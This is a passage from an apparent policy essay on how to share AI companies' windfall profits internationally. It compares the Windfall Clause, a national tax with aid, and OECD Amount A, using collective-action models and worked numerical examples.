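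OpenAI and Anthropic haven't reserved a share for other countries, and the leading American plans for a public wealth fund would pay only Americans. A contract that names foreign beneficiaries would be better than a national tax at sharing the gains abroad, but private giving in general isn't.

### What a tax does better

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxes are often more legitimate than the Windfall Clause, because voters can remove the people who set them. They also expect companies to comply more reliably with a tax.

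Governments are better placed than firms to ensure compliance in collecting the money, but not in sharing it between countries. The US Treasury can take 21% of a company's profit without its consent, yet in 2025 the country gave only about 0.09% of its national income in aid. Members of the European Union pay each other reliably, but they have a common court and market.

Legitimacy also depends on whose consent matters. A tax that Congress passes is democratic for Americans, but people in Malawi have no more say in it than in the decisions of a private fund. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes the Clause as a middle way between philanthropy and taxation. It also describes representative deliberation, which a distributor could use to make its choices more legitimate. Organizers randomly select a group that mirrors the population, and the group hears from experts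 before making recommendations. Meta has run something close to a global version. A group like this could recommend how to divide a windfall between countries, though nobody could vote it out afterward.

### Why large groups fail to pay

These arguments don't settle whether a few companies would find it easier to cooperate than many governments, but the size of the group might matter. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested members of a large group won't contribute to a goal, even if they all agree on it, unless somebody forces them to or gives each contributor a separate reward.

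Companies can free-ride on one another when sharing the gains depends on a clause they choose to sign. A national tax would prevent this among American AI companies, because the United States can make them all pay. But nobody can make the United States send the money abroad, so governments could then free-ride on one another.

In Olson's account, small groups do better than large ones, but they usually give less than would be best for the whole group. Their larger members also tend to contribute a disproportionate share. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) presented data from NATO and the United Nations that fit both predictions.

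Esteban and Ray (2001) discuss the counterargument that a larger group may produce more of a benefit than a smaller one if nobody can be shut out of it. A fund with 50 donors could then raise more in total than a fund with five, even if each donor gave less.

### A model of who joins

Suppose each of N identical parties can make one contribution. A contribution costs the giver c and brings every party, including the giver, a benefit of b, where b is smaller than c. For governments, the benefit might be more stable neighbors, and for AI companies, a public friendlier to the industry. No party would contribute alone, but all would be better off if everyone contributed, as long as N × b is more than c.

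*Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) analyzes this model for countries that reduce pollution. The countries that join do whatever is best for the members as a group. Each contribution costs c and brings each member a benefit of b, so a group of k members contributes only if k × b is at least c, or equivalently if k is at least c/b. The stable group size is the smallest whole number that meets this condition.

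If b is $1 billion and c is $2.5 billion, c/b is 2.5 and the stable group has three members. The table shows what everyone would get if all the members contributed.

| Members | Net gain for each member | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −$0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| 3 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 4 | $1.5 billion | $4 billion |
| 190 | $187.5 billion | No outsiders |

If one member leaves a group of three, the other two stop contributing, because they would each pay $2.5 billion for $2 billion of benefits. The member that leaves would then get nothing instead of $0.5 billion, so each member does better to stay. If one member leaves a group of four, the other three keep contributing. The member that leaves gets $3 billion instead of $1.5 billion, so it does better to leave.

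A group of three includes every firm in a three-firm industry, but only three of 190 states. The other 187 states each gain $3 billion without contributing, and the world gains less than 2% of what it would if every state contributed.

The number three comes from the ratio of cost to benefit, not from anything special about small groups.

If c were $189.5 billion, all 190 states would join, but each would gain only $0.5 billion. The economist Scott Barrett proved a similar result in his own model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). Depending on the problem, full cooperation may be possible among 200 countries or impossible among even three, but 200 countries can manage it only when they have little to gain.

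A high c/b can also keep the firms in a small industry from signing. If c/b were 3.5, three firms would not sign, since they would pay more than they got back even if all three signed. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this problem by arguing that signing early costs a firm less than the goodwill it earns. In the model, that puts c below b, so each firm would sign regardless of what the others did. As a windfall gets closer, c rises and free-riding becomes a problem again.

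Other versions of the model let countries choose how much to contribute. Typically only two or three countries join without extra incentives, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026). Laboratory experiments moderately support this prediction. But Karp and Simon show that it depends on earlier researchers' assumption that the cost of each further cut in pollution rises at a steady or increasing pace. If the extra cost levels off instead, for example because a new technology takes over, a stable group can be any size. This is less encouraging for transfers of money, because no technology can reduce the cost of giving away a dollar.

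### Threats, courts and rewards

Members could try to hold a larger group together by threatening to stop contributing if anyone leaves. Barrett argues that a large group wouldn't carry out the threat. If one of 190 members left, the other 189 would each give up $186.5 billion by stopping, so they would rather keep contributing. In the group of three, the remaining two gain by stopping, so the threat is believable.

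The number of parties matters for the contract that Bova and colleagues assume, which takes effect only if every competitor signs. In a three-firm industry, two firms could credibly refuse to go ahead without the third. If a treaty needed all 190 states and the last one refused, the others would probably lower the requirement.

Companies also have a legal advantage over states, apart from being fewer. Barrett points out that companies can sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it, while an agreement between states has to be self-enforcing. But a court can't make a company sign, and it may award little in damages if the company breaks the contract before the windfall arrives.

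Economists disagree about whether it is harder to get parties to join an agreement or to keep it. Barrett finds that a treaty strong enough to stop members from leaving will also stop them from cheating, because cheating does the others no more harm than leaving. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, replies in effect that a cheater benefits until the others notice. The Clause looks more like Harstad's case, because a company signs once but decides every year how much profit to report.

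The separate rewards that Olson described can enlarge the group. In the example, a party that joins a group already large enough to contribute pays $2.5 billion and gets back $1 billion from its own contribution, so joining costs it $1.5 billion. It would join if the reward for members or the penalty for staying out were worth more than $1.5 billion. Grabisch and colleagues likewise find that charging countries to leave an agreement can make the stable group larger.

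The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, penalizes countries that stay out by restricting trade with them. Nearly every country has joined. Barrett contrasts the treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no such restrictions.

A smaller reward is enough to secure a smaller contribution. If access to a market is worth $1 billion to a company, it won't accept a net cost of $1.5 billion to keep that access, but it would accept a contribution half the size, with a net cost of $0.75 billion. Harstad also finds that modest agreements can attract more members, which fits the success of the flu levy and the 15% minimum tax. Neither the levy nor the tax shows that companies or governments would agree to share a large part of a windfall.

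### Two host states instead of 190

Comparing three firms with 190 states exaggerates the difference between the routes. Almost all leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so a transfer needs money from two governments. Most of the others would only receive money and would have little reason to refuse it. Amount A, the OECD proposal to reallocate taxing rights over large multinationals' profits, involved 138 governments, but the United States could block it on its own.

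Having only two payers doesn't guarantee a deal. If the United States and China each faced the ratio of 2.5 in the example, neither would pay, because even if both did, each would spend $2.5 billion and gain only $2 billion. The model also leaves out Olson's observation that a large member may gain enough to pay alone. A country that gained $3 billion from its own $2.5 billion contribution would pay even if the rest of the world free-rode. The size of the American aid cuts suggests that the current administration doesn't think the United States gains more from foreign aid than it spends.

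A treaty could also attract nearly every state and still have no money. In research on unequal countries described by Grabisch and colleagues, the large stable agreements consist mostly of countries that contribute little. A treaty on AI profits that included 188 recipients but neither host state would be an extreme example.

Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that receiving countries look for a champion with bargaining power, and name India. When they wrote in 2025, India was the largest open market for the big technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market.

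### Newcomers and the host state's veto

The Windfall Clause binds only the companies that sign it, so a company founded later owes nothing unless it also signs. Cheap open models make this more likely to matter, because a new developer can build on a model that somebody else paid to train. Investors might also prefer companies that haven't signed, which could help a less public-spirited firm develop advanced AI first. O'Keefe and colleagues say the Clause may not be worth pursuing if bad incentives like this prove unavoidable.

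A national tax automatically covers a new company if it is based in the country. But an American tax, like the Clause, would not cover an American company's Chinese competitor.

The host state also has power over a company's giving. In the United States, private giving doesn't need a yearly vote in Congress, but Congress could still obstruct it. A donation of $100 billion could save a company up to $21 billion in tax, and Congress might object to losing that revenue for causes abroad. It could remove the deduction, or tax the windfall so heavily that the company struggled to pay both the tax and the distributor. It could also forbid payments to particular countries, as governments already do with sanctions.

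An agreement among a few firms is easier to start, because an organizer has only a few boards to persuade, but a broken promise is harder to punish. If one of three signatories stopped paying, the other two could stop as well, though this would mainly hurt the people expecting the money. Customers and governments that depended on the defaulting company's AI would find it hard to punish the company by giving up its products.

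### A trillion dollars under three rules

How much each route would raise depends on the rules as well as on who agrees to them. Suppose an American company makes a pre-tax profit of $1 trillion in 2026, on revenue of $2 trillion. It reports all its profit in the United States and pays 21% tax there. It makes 40% of its sales in the United States, 40% in other rich countries, 19% in middle-income countries and 1% in the poorest countries.

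The three rules are the 2020 Windfall Clause with gross world product (GWP) at $128 trillion, an American law that sends a tenth of the tax to poorer countries, and Amount A. The company gets no tax deduction for its donation under the Windfall Clause. Under Amount A, other countries tax the profit allocated to them at 25%, and the United States does not tax that profit.

- Clause: 1% × ($1,000 billion − $128 billion) = $8.7 billion
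- National tax with aid: 10% × 21% × $1,000 billion = $21 billion
- Profit reassigned by Amount A: 25% × ($1,000 billion − $200 billion) = $200 billion
- Tax that other countries collect on their 60% of it: 25% × $120 billion = $30 billion

| Who receives it | Clause | National tax with aid | Amount A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $781 billion | $790 billion | $785 billion |
| United States government | $210 billion | $189 billion | $185 billion |
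| Other rich countries | Nothing, if the distributor favors poorer ones | Nothing | $20 billion |
| Middle-income countries | The distributor decides | Congress decides | $9.5 billion |
| Poorest countries | Up to $8.7 billion | Up to $21 billion | $0.5 billion |

Amount A sends the most money abroad, but two-thirds of it goes to countries that are already rich. The tax with aid could do the most for the poorest countries, but that result depends on the assumption that Congress passes on a tenth of the revenue. If the United States instead gave 0.09% of the extra $1 trillion in national income, the same share of income it gave in 2025, the poorest countries would get at most $0.9 billion.

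The Clause raises the least because a profit of $1 trillion is below 1% of GWP, where the 20% rate begins. Once profit passes about $1.4 trillion, the Clause raises more for people abroad than either of the other rules. At $3 trillion, with the same profit margin and pattern of sales, it raises $356 billion, compared with $63 billion from a tenth of the tax and $90 billion from Amount A. But if three companies made $1 trillion each, the Clause would raise $26 billion in total, while the other two amounts would stay the same.

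All three rules miss gains that reach customers as lower prices. Suppose competition forces the company in the example to charge $900 billion less for the same services. Its profit falls to $100 billion on revenue of $1.1 trillion. That profit is too small to trigger the Clause, and the margin is too low for Amount A to apply. A tenth of the American tax on that profit is $2.1 billion.

If customers in the poorest countries got 1% of the price cut, they would save $9 billion, slightly more than the whole payment under the Clause before prices fell. But only people and businesses that could use AI would benefit from those savings, whereas a distributor could have paid for clinics or given cash to people without electricity.

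### Combining the routes

A company could sign a clause now, and O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommend letting a global tax replace it later, but not a poorly designed national tax. Because that distinction would be hard to write into the contract in advance, they would have an independent body decide. A signatory could petition that body to set aside all or part of its obligation.

A company with a $3 trillion profit would owe $630 billion in ordinary American tax, compared with $356 billion under the Clause. If any tax counted, the company would owe nothing under the Clause, and no other country would receive anything. The company would also choose when to petition, and it would have a strong incentive to describe a weak tax as legitimate.

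A simpler contract could reduce the company's payment under the Clause by the extra tax it owes because of a global agreement. Under Amount A, the company with a $3 trillion profit would pay $90 billion abroad but about $76 billion less in the United States, so its payment under the Clause should fall by the difference, about $14 billion. The company would then lose nothing from the agreement and have less reason to lobby against it, although companies that hadn't signed the contract would still object.

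Governments could also receive the money from a clause. Seger and colleagues list state governments among the bodies a distributor might fund, alongside charities and infrastructure projects. Funding governments would give elected officials in the receiving countries a say without requiring Congress to vote for aid. If the distributor expected officials to divert the money, it could choose a different channel.

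Countries that control access to large markets could require companies to sign a clause before selling there. Access would be the kind of separate reward that Olson described, and the condition would cover new companies as soon as they tried to sell in those markets. The condition wouldn't cover an open model that people download for free, though it could cover companies that charge for running one.

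None of these combinations deals with a future in which AI makes the world much richer but nobody earns a windfall. The old aid target would cover that case, because it is a share of national income. At 0.7%, an extra $1 trillion of income would provide $7 billion for other countries. But relying on the target would bring back the yearly vote in Congress, unless the United States agreed to a longer commitment.
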